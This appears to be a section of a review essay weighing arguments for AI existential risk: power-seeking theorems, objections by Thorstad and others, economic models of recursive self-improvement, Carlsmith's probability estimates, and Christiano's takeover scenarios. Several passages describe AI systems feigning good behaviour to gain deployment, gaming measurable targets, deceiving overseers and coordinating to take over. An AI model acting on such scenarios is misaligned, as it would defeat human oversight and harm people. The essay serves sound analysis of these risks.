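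The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that a superintelligence would fail so badly. He accepts that small failures are common. For example, one simple agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys instead. But he thinks such blunders are less likely when a system has learned from texts covering nearly all of human knowledge. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused, for sensible moral reasons.

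This is a fair objection to older stories in which a machine takes an instruction too literally, but it is a weaker answer to Yudkowsky and Soares. They can accept that an advanced AI will know exactly what people want, because it could know this and still act against their interests, as a con artist does. What a model says about an imaginary case is also limited evidence of what it would do, which needs to be tested with experiments on real models.

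### Three times in four

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tried to give instrumental convergence a mathematical basis. Its theorems are about the best course of action in simple environments, whatever the agent's psychology. They are a response to some critics who had said that fears of power-hungry AI come from imagining machines as people.

A small example illustrates the main idea. An agent must choose between two branches. The left leads to a single end state, in which the agent is off. The right leads to a room from which the agent can go to any one of three end states. Once it reaches an end state, it stays there forever. Only the end states carry rewards, and because nobody knows the agent's goal, all four rewards are random numbers drawn independently from the same range.

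The best policy is to go to the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have it, so the best policy goes left one time in four and right three times in four. The agent goes right more often because three of the four end states are there, not because it fears being off.

The theorems by Turner and colleagues do not require the rewards to be random. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. The off state gets the 4 in 6 of these, and one of the states on the right gets it in the other 18. The theorems count reassignments in this way, so the conclusion that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open refers to most of the reassigned versions of each function. In an environment much like this, the original paper proved that at least half favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli raised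 this to at least three-quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They suggested that in the video game Pac-Man, where a living player can reach many more end states, perhaps one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

Turner and colleagues also define the power an agent has in a state *s*:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

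V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from that state on, and R(*s*) is the reward for already being there, which the agent can no longer influence. The average runs over the possible reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each reward in the example is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the formula reduces to the average best reward within reach, which is 0.5 in the off state and 0.75 in the room on the right.

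Power in this sense is the ability to achieve whatever goals one might turn out to have, and it need not be power over anyone. The paper explicitly leaves open when agents that seek power would disempower others, and only conjectures that they would accumulate resources at others' expense. Its theorems also cover only perfect policies in finite environments, and real AI systems are far from perfect.

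### What the theorems leave out

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that power would help an agent achieve many possible goals. The second is that many agents will pursue power. The third is that they will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The extinction argument needs something like the third claim, but the theorems directly support only the first.

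He also considers a different environment, in which developers replace the off state with Dreamland, a large set of states where the machine does nothing but count sheep. The machine can move freely between these states but can never leave Dreamland. With nine such states, the example above has twelve places where the highest reward could be, so the best policy is to enter Dreamland in three cases out of four. If the theorem shows that machines will avoid shutdown, it should also show that developers can solve the problem by adding more states like these.

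Thorstad expects defenders to reply that no sensible machine would care which sheep it was counting, and he has some sympathy with this. But if they are right, the number of states does not determine what a machine will do, and the original argument about shutdown is no longer convincing either. A defender could say that most goals concern the world outside the machine, where Dreamland's states are all alike but a factory differs from a forest. That seems right to me about many goals, but it assumes something about what AI systems value, and the theorem was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

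Thorstad's last objection is to the reshuffling of rewards. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he assigns to these outcomes would describe a robber, but that does not show he could easily have become one. His upbringing did not assign values to outcomes at random, and listing more crimes he might have committed does not make him more likely to commit one. Training does not assign an AI system's values at random either. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warned that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

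In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes random goals for the sake of argument and still reaches a weaker result than Bostrom's. He finds that rational agents with random desires would lean towards preserving those desires, leaving less to chance and keeping more choices open. He finds no similar lean towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. As Thorstad reports, Gallow also argues that disempowering humanity might close off options, because the machine would have fewer agents to interact with. And an agent that prefers to have options need not do everything possible to avoid ever losing them.

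The theorems are valid, and they show that a machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown without a human-like survival instinct. How much this matters depends on how well training shapes the machine's goals. If training works as Thorstad expects, the share of all conceivable goals that favour power is irrelevant. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, training may produce goals odd enough that this share is a rough guide to whether the machine would seek power.

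### Would a superintelligence discover morality?

Chalmers wrote that whether an intelligence explosion would be good depends partly on how intelligence relates to value. He contrasted Hume's view with Immanuel Kant's view that reason requires moral conduct. If Kant was right, machines that became far more rational than people might also become far more moral, and premise 4 would be doubtful.

Bostrom replied to this kind of objection with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Perhaps this is irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, a machine might lack whatever faculty reveals moral truths and still be brilliant at achieving its goals. Even a moral machine might be dangerous, because it might conclude that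 the Earth could support much happier beings and that it was obliged to replace humans with them.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022) that the case for extinction uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines will surpass people in every respect relies on general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. The orthogonality thesis relies on a narrower skill at choosing the means to a goal. A machine with general intelligence could ask whether calculating pi was worth doing, while one with only the narrower skill might not surpass people in every respect.

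One reply is to use the narrow sense of "intelligence" throughout. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* goes in this direction by suggesting "efficiency" as a better word for what the thesis describes. Even Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, defined intelligent behaviour as complex behaviour that helps to reach goals. A machine good enough at reaching goals could defeat people in war, business and persuasion, which is all the extinction argument requires of it.

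This answer avoids the ambiguity but doesn't fully answer the objection. A machine that could win a war of persuasion would have to understand moral arguments very well, and it might apply them to itself. It would need some existing reason to do so, since changing its goal looks like a loss by its own standards. But people sometimes give up deeply held aims after thinking about them, and an argument from definitions can't show that a machine trained on human reasoning never would.

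### Possible, likely and testable

In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's 2014 book of the same name, Ben Goertzel (2015) complained that formal arguments that disaster is possible often turn into informal claims that it is likely. This mistake is easy to make with the orthogonality thesis. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) draws attention to the words "could be" in Bostrom's supposition that programmers could give an AI fixed and overwhelming final goals. Such a goal would survive any amount of moral reflection, but someone has to show that real machines are likely to have one.

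Goertzel is right that the orthogonality thesis alone doesn't show what a superintelligence would be likely to want. Instrumental convergence and the argument about training are meant to show that. His second complaint, that Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat the dangers of reward-maximizing machines as dangers of AI in general, applies more directly to these two arguments. He prefers an account on which intelligence organizes itself and develops along with its surroundings, without a fixed reward to maximize. Such a machine might never turn the Earth into computers to calculate pi. But it would also be hard to predict, and its changing aims could become dangerous, which was de Garis's original worry.

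Another objection is that nobody could prove these predictions wrong. Omohundro described his drives as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, so if a machine lacks them, a defender can always say that someone counteracted them. The prediction about the pi machine is even harder to disprove, because the machine behaves perfectly until it can win. Suppose that a safe machine would pass a test 99 percent of the time and a scheming one 95 percent. Someone who began with even odds that a machine was safe would be only about 51 percent confident after it passed.

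The charge is fair against anyone who treats both good and bad behaviour as confirmation. It does not apply to every step of the argument, because researchers can get evidence from weaker machines. They can check whether training for one goal produces another, and whether systems resist changes to their goals more as they become more capable. If capable systems with long-term goals kept accepting correction when they could easily have avoided it and did not know anyone was watching, that would count against Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments. People who expect a superintelligence to be kind face the same difficulty, since nobody can test that prediction directly until one exists.

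## Models and measurements of recursive self-improvement

Premise 2 of the extinction argument is that machines with human-level ability will improve themselves until they far exceed that level. De Garis's take-off point depends on the same assumption. Philosophers and economists have asked whether each improvement would be harder to find than the last, and AI companies now publish a few of the figures needed to answer this.

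### A chain reaction of designs

Chalmers based his case for an intelligence explosion on the proportionality thesis, that a more intelligent designer can always build a proportionately more intelligent machine. Suppose people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that machine can build a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and the 49th machine will be over 100 times as intelligent as a person. Now suppose each gain is half the one before: 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5. The total gain will stay below 22 percent, however many machines are built. Chalmers thought diminishing returns of this kind were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion.

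He gave little evidence that returns would not diminish. He suggested that Alan Turing was only slightly better at designing things than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. It also concerns design talent rather than intelligence, since some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than he was and designed no computers.

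Chalmers can accept the point about talent. He showed that the argument works for any ability that helps its owner create machines with more of it, and programming is an obvious candidate. The gains need not continue forever, because a hundredfold increase might be enough for superintelligence. But he still needs a reason to expect them to last for about fifty generations, and one comparison between Turing and everyone else does not justify that expectation.

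Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much further improvement a machine gets when it uses each improvement to improve itself again. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by splitting uranium atoms, and dies out if *k* is below 1. Fermi's team raised *k* to 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, growing about 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes before they shut the reactor down.

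The growth was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the neutrons that emerge at once, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. AI research also has quick and slow feedback. A company can start using better software within days, but a new chip factory takes years to build. The same amount of feedback could therefore produce explosive growth or a long boom, depending on whether it comes through software or new chip factories.

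Yudkowsky described three possibilities. With *k* well below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. With *k* slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. With *k* far above 1, there is an intelligence explosion. He defended this third possibility partly by citing human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains were apparently not becoming drastically harder to find. Yudkowsky called this "incredibly oversimplified". Evolution is also a blind search, in which smarter hominins did not help design the next brain, so the argument provides little evidence about how much a smarter designer would speed up progress.

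### Do improvements get too hard to find?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. Drug companies won over 40 approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Moore's law held between 1971 and 2014, but the research effort behind each doubling of transistors rose 18-fold. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would do no better in the long run, because the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the people working on them.

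The figures for chips also support a reply to Thorstad. Over those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip rose about three million-fold, while research effort rose 18-fold. If the chips themselves had been doing the research, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research effort, effort would have grown far faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. So even if improvements get harder to find, Thorstad still needs to show that the difficulty grows faster than the research effort the improved machines can add.

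He answers that doubling the number of transistors does not double intelligence. If it did, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. On measures from chess ratings to weather prediction, he reports, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains. This is a good reason not to equate computing power with intelligence the way de Garis tended to. But whether growth looks fast or slow also depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the stronger player's odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds of winning.

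Scales with a maximum are even more misleading. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that returns are diminishing, citing AI systems' annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025 even though companies were spending far more. But scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so the gains had to shrink as the systems approached full marks.

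Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can stop an explosion. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the last tenth not at all, the whole process runs at most ten times as fast. Even so, a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of research into a year, and part of that research could go into automating the last tenth. Physics sets limits too, since the transistors on the best chips are only about ten atoms wide. Chalmers replied that it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the highest intelligence that physics allows. That is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is impossible, but not to the claim that it would take a long time to build.

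Thorstad's case is strongest against the fastest forecasts. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its original level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months, because improvements get easier to find as the machine gets smarter. Bostrom justified this assumption by supposing that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant research effort, but Thorstad points out that the effort was far from constant.

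### The condition for speeding up

Economists have a standard way to weigh growing effort against growing difficulty. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation dating from 1995. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how little computing it takes to train a system of a given ability. Between 2019 and 2026 the computing needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell about 700-fold, so on this measure *A* rose 700-fold. Let *L* be the amount of research effort. Then

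growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The constant *c* only sets the units. The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. With β = 0.5, once the software is four times as efficient, the same researchers make progress half as fast.

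Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and the company buys no more chips. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so *L* rises in step with *A*. Putting *A* in place of *L* gives

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up only if λ is greater than β. Suppose the difference is 0.2. Each time *A* doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. The doubling times add up to 1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + …, or about 7.7 times the first, so *A* doubles infinitely many times in a finite period. If the difference is −0.2, the software still improves without limit, but each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last.

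If efficiency initially triples every year, the first doubling takes between seven and eight months. A thousandfold gain, which is about ten doublings, then takes 3.7 years if λ exceeds β by 0.2, 6.3 years if they are equal, and nearly 13 years if λ is 0.2 below β. An explosion within weeks would also require automation to increase research effort enormously at the start. With λ = 0.7, a hundredfold jump in effort would make progress about 25 times as fast, and the thousandfold gain would take less than two months if λ exceeds β by 0.2.

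Training an AI system always takes some computation, so efficiency has a ceiling, and the equation for the accelerating case must fail before *A* reaches it. The infinity in that equation is therefore not a prediction about a real machine. Thorstad gives an example of the same mistake. In 1960, when the world's population was growing faster and faster, a well-known model implied that it would become infinite in 2026. But we cannot infer where growth stops from the fact that the equation fails. Software could reach its ceiling soon after matching people, or only after far exceeding them.

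Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity. They mostly study what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in staff or chips. For an intelligence explosion in this report's sense, that acceleration must last until machines are far more intelligent than people.

### Estimating the return to research

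To find out whether λ exceeds β, Cunningham and colleagues use past growth to estimate the ratio λ/β, which they call the return to research and development. When progress is steady, extra effort exactly makes up for extra difficulty, and λ/β equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that software efficiency triples every year and that research effort, which includes both staff and computing for experiments, does too, so the ratio is about 1. Fully automated research on fixed hardware would then be almost exactly on the line between speeding up and slowing down.

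There are good reasons not to rely on this figure. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing estimates measure how efficiently companies train AI systems. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs trained systems, and nobody knows whether the returns are similar. Software also improved while companies were rapidly buying more chips, so some of the apparent progress in software may be due to the chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small ones in small runs. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers might find fewer ideas that bring such large gains.

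Researchers also need chips to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked whether more thinking could make up for a shortage of computing. They estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is high if researchers and computing can easily replace each other. If σ is close to zero, extra researchers are of little use without more computing.

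In their main model, Whitfill and Wu found that research labor can replace computing power quite easily, so a shortage of chips need not stop an intelligence explosion. When they allowed for the growing amount of computing power that experiments on the largest systems require, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other, fell to about zero. In that case, a million AI researchers sharing today's chips would achieve little more than the present staff. Their data on wages and research computing were limited, and Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both of them, call the findings inconclusive.

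AI researchers might find ways around the shortage. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests that they could learn more from small experiments, run experiments more efficiently, or look for improvements that need no experiments. These approaches could well work for making existing programs run faster, but they are less convincing for discoveries like the transformer, because small experiments can easily miss an idea that helps mainly at large scale.

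A shortage of human work could also slow self-improvement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes more efficient AI, which lets a company do more research on the same chips, from more capable AI, which can take over tasks that previously only people could do. While people still do a tenth of the work, Thorstad's tenfold limit applies. More capable systems that cut the human share to a hundredth would raise that limit to a hundredfold. But the paper's model leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments, so it cannot settle the dispute that Whitfill and Wu began.

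In practice, companies can buy more chips. Better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue pays for more chips, and the chips help make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could help sustain an acceleration even if the software loop is too weak by itself. Like Fermi's delayed neutrons, the revenue loop takes time to work, so people would have longer to notice what was happening, though they might also be less inclined to stop something so profitable.

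### Nine percent against fifteen

AI can speed up progress without doing all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues asked how much more research gets done as AI improves. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. By their figures, doubling software efficiency leads to systems that score about 4.5 points higher. If the return to research is 1, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research effort needed to keep improving at the same rate. To sustain that rate, each 4.5-point gain must therefore roughly double research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

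They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared has been 9 percent per point. At that rate, 4.5 points increase research effort by only about half. If the supply of people and chips stopped growing, each doubling in efficiency would take longer than the last.

Feedback can make companies' progress much faster without reaching the threshold for an explosion. At 9 percent per point, a 10 percent gain in software efficiency raises research effort enough to add nearly 6 percent more, which in turn adds about 3.4 percent, and so on, for a total of about 24 percent. If the supply of people and chips kept growing steadily and the feedback stayed this strong, software would eventually improve about 2.4 times as fast as it would without feedback.

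The threshold of 15 percent is itself uncertain, largely because nobody knows exactly how fast software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from 2.5-fold a year, for the initial training of the largest systems, to tenfold a year for everything that goes into a finished system. Putting these into their formula, with research effort still tripling every year, gives very different thresholds:

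| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Return to research | Threshold (extra research effort per index point) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18 percent |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15 percent |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13 percent |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7 percent |

Under the highest estimate, the current 9 percent already meets the threshold. That estimate may include progress that came from more chips or better data, and if so, the true threshold is higher.

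A figure from OpenAI also suggests a higher threshold. In July 2026 the company said that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, each unit of effort has produced less progress than they calculated. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of research spending goes to running these systems, but if it were 5 percent, for example, counting the growth in that spending over those six months would reduce the return to research from 1 to about 0.7 and raise the threshold to about 21 percent.

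The estimate of 9 percent is no firmer, because it relies on what engineers say about their own productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported getting 1.4 to 2 times as much done with AI. Staff at the AI company Anthropic reported getting about four times as much done, according to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document that describes the model's abilities and risks. Favaro and Clark (2026) reported that the code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The last two figures are Anthropic's own reports about a product it sells.

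These figures are less contradictory than they look. If programming takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the researcher finishes the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. More code also does not necessarily mean more useful code. The threshold depends on how much research the company gains from each further improvement in AI, which even an accurate figure for one researcher's productivity would not show. A randomised trial that gave some teams better AI than others would be much more informative.

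According to system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026, their models generally beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but often failed at complicated debugging. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising recently, and they do not rule out that it will soon cross the threshold. El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement. That is still true of improvement without human direction, but it is no longer a good reason to ignore the feedback.

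In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) accepts that AI systems have improved some of the algorithms used to train them, but he thinks the hardest part of recursive self-improvement is still missing. He compares this to chemists who can make some components of a cell but cannot assemble a living one. He also asks what an AI system would have optimised to discover calculus or quantum mechanics, since these discoveries changed what scientists were trying to do.

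The question about calculus is serious if superintelligence requires ideas that new. The comparison with cells is weaker, because chemists have to start a process in a lifeless mixture, whereas AI research is already under way and companies can automate its tasks one at a time. Progress can also accelerate while people still supply the most original ideas, although those ideas would become the bottleneck as everything else got faster.

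Such a bottleneck could turn an explosion into what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If a system spends half its computing on each of two processes and AI can improve only one, the whole system can become at most twice as efficient, even if the improved process ends up needing no computing at all. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity can at most double its speed. AI research could therefore pass the threshold, speed up for a while and fall back below it long before producing a superintelligence.

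### From faster research to godlike ability

An AI system might be very good at improving AI software but much worse at other things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve AI software, from *broad* ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. A company can quickly check whether a change has made a program faster, so an AI system can practise this kind of work repeatedly. It takes far longer to find out whether a new drug is safe or a business strategy works. Narrow capabilities could therefore accelerate while broad ones improved at an ordinary pace.

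Chalmers had seen the same difficulty, that an explosion in programming ability matters only if other abilities, such as doing science or waging war, rise with it. He suspected that enough of them would, partly because a brilliant programmer could build machines with those abilities, but he called the extent of the connection an open question.

In a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine out of ten said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. Firms take time to adopt new technology, so the survey does not measure what AI could do for them, but it suggests that rapid progress inside AI companies can coexist with slow change elsewhere.

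Even a machine with broad abilities would have to learn about the world. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated researchers who choose ideas and test them. The more intelligent ones chose better ideas, but their tests took just as long. A researcher who always chose the best idea needed about 9 units of time to make all the available discoveries in a digital setting, and 902 in a physical setting, where each test took 100 times as long. This researcher could never be more than ten times as fast as one who deliberately chose the best idea one time in ten and otherwise guessed.

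The tenfold limit follows from Luuk's assumptions that researchers test one idea at a time and that greater intelligence doesn't help them design a more informative test. A real superintelligence might run thousands of experiments at once or find answers in existing data. The limit also rises if the weaker researcher is worse at choosing which ideas to test. But Luuk's basic point still holds, because thinking harder does not make cells divide faster or shorten the time it takes to build a factory.

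This affects the scenario Yudkowsky used to illustrate an intelligence explosion. His machine first improves its own software and acquires more hardware, until it can predict protein structures. It then emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver within three days, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. AI systems have since become very good at predicting protein structures, but this has not led to molecular factories. A superintelligence would presumably get much further, but to keep to Yudkowsky's timetable it would need designs that worked after very few attempts, in a field where human designs often fail.

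Luuk makes an exception for purely digital work, where trial and error can be very fast. A machine could practise breaking into computers millions of times on copies of real software without waiting for laboratory results. It might therefore become superhuman at hacking long before it could invent a new weapon or build a factory, and people already use computers to run power grids, banks and hospitals.

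## Loss-of-control arguments that need no intelligence explosion

Humans could lose control of an AI system that runs a power grid or a bank even if the system is not superintelligent. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that AI could endanger humanity's existence without meeting the usual definitions of human-level AI, let alone superintelligence. Other writers have described in more detail how this might happen. They disagree about whether the AI systems would have to seek power, but none of their accounts requires an intelligence explosion.

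### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, business strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They also understand the world well enough to see what they could do with power over people. Such a system could be worse than people at many other things.

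Carlsmith asked whether systems like these would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming that the ones before it are true:

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
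| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 percent.

Carlsmith gave the premise about difficulty a probability of only 40 percent, although he accepted instrumental convergence as a reason for AI systems to seek power. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any circumstances. But developers may only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it meets, and they can limit its abilities, monitor it and train it out of any power-seeking they observe. He also thought companies would be reluctant to deploy a system they distrusted, for fear of lawsuits,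 regulation and personal harm, unless it deceived them or they feared losing to a competitor.

His other 40 percent reflects the hope that people would respond to early disasters. A trillion dollars in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far from the end of human self-government. Nuclear accidents led some countries to use less nuclear power, and ethical objections have kept people from cloning humans. But the response to dangerous AI could fail if the systems improved too quickly, or if safe ones cost more or performed worse than risky ones. A system might also wait to act against people until it could win, as Bostrom's pi machine would.

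If the trillion-dollar disaster happens and shows that the first four premises are true, only the last two remain uncertain. Someone who accepts these numbers should then raise their probability of an existential catastrophe from 5 percent to 38 percent.

None of Carlsmith's premises requires anyone to die. He thought humanity might one day be right to share power with AI systems, but that people should choose this knowingly. He gave his last premise a probability of 95 percent because he expected the future to be far worse if power-seeking machines forced it on people. A reader who thinks such machines might create a good future would give it a lower probability.

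In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. Quite small changes to the premises' probabilities can double the result. For example, raising both 40 percent figures to 57 percent gives just over 10 percent. His low and high estimates for the premises gave results from about 0.1 percent to 40 percent.

Some critics object to the method. People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so dividing an argument into more steps tends to lower the final probability. If someone assigns 80 percent to each of six claims that are all certain, the product is only 26 percent. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the "multiple stage fallacy". People may also assign too little probability to the later premises because they find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have come true. And an AI system could cause a catastrophe without satisfying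 all six premises.

Carlsmith discussed all three problems. He recast the argument with three premises, which he gave probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This is a weak check because he already knew his first answer, as he more or less admitted. His better reply was that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also mentioned a bias that would make his estimate too high, since most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. The objection shows only that 5 percent could easily be too low.

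### Goals that are easy to measure

Two years earlier, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had described a slower catastrophe in *What failure looks like* (2019). He started from the fact that machine learning works by trial and error, which requires a way to score the results. An AI system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice because developers can check whether he does. It is much harder to train a system to help Bob work out whether Alice would improve the country, because nobody can quickly tell whether it worked. As AI improves, society therefore gets much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, while people still have to rely on their own judgement for the rest.

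Suppose a city uses an AI system to reduce the number of reported crimes. At first the system sends patrols where crimes are common. Once it has made the easy gains, it lowers the number further by discouraging complaints and hiding police failures. The mayor notices and adds a survey of victims, so the system learns to influence the survey. Eventually only other AI systems can understand what the police system is doing, and those systems also have goals chosen because they were easy to measure.

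Christiano expected similar trouble with corporate profits, investors' wealth and public approval of new laws. People would get richer for a while, and experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. He called this scenario "going out with a whimper" and expected human values to end up as one weak influence among many.

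This scenario is easy to believe because governments and companies already chase misleading targets. But people also discover that targets are misleading and replace them. Christiano's argument depends on AI worsening the deception faster than it helps people see through it. The scenario is his account of what would happen if researchers failed to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Part of the remedy would be an adviser that tried to help Bob understand the election.

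### Systems that fail together

The catastrophe could also end suddenly. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that wanted influence and understood its situation would perform well in order to get deployed. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. Instrumental convergence suggests that they might be common. But developers change their systems gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right goals before it was clever enough to gain anything by pretending to have them. If developers then gave more power to systems that seemed well behaved, any that wanted influence would have a reason to seem well behaved.

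Such systems would do useful work for years. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano imagines a world full of fast, expert AI systems that people struggle to understand, partly because AI now does the work of learning a field well enough to apply AI there. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes some of the systems stop cooperating. Their failures deepen the crisis, and more systems stop cooperating.

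This is dangerous because the failures are connected. Suppose separate AI systems run a city's electricity, water and payments, and each has a one percent chance of failing in a crisis. If the failures are independent, all three fail together only once in a million crises. If the systems are copies of one model, or are waiting for the same opportunity, the chance could be close to one percent. Testing each system separately would not show which case applies.

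Christiano called this "going out with a bang", though he also described a quiet version in which generals find that their automated forces ignore an order. A reader commented under the essay that people had wrongly taken these scenarios to exclude robot armies. By then any effective army would consist of machines, so the systems that controlled it could kill people who resisted, though Christiano's argument does not depend on such killing.

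In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano guessed that failing to align AI would make the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation. This differs from a 10 or 20 percent chance of extinction, because certainly losing a fifth of the future's value would give the same figure as a one-in-five chance of losing all of it.

### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future even if every AI system does exactly what its operator asks, because AI would remove the reason that economies and governments serve people.

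People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but also simply because institutions need them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people more than elections do, although it is easy to overlook because nobody has lived without it.

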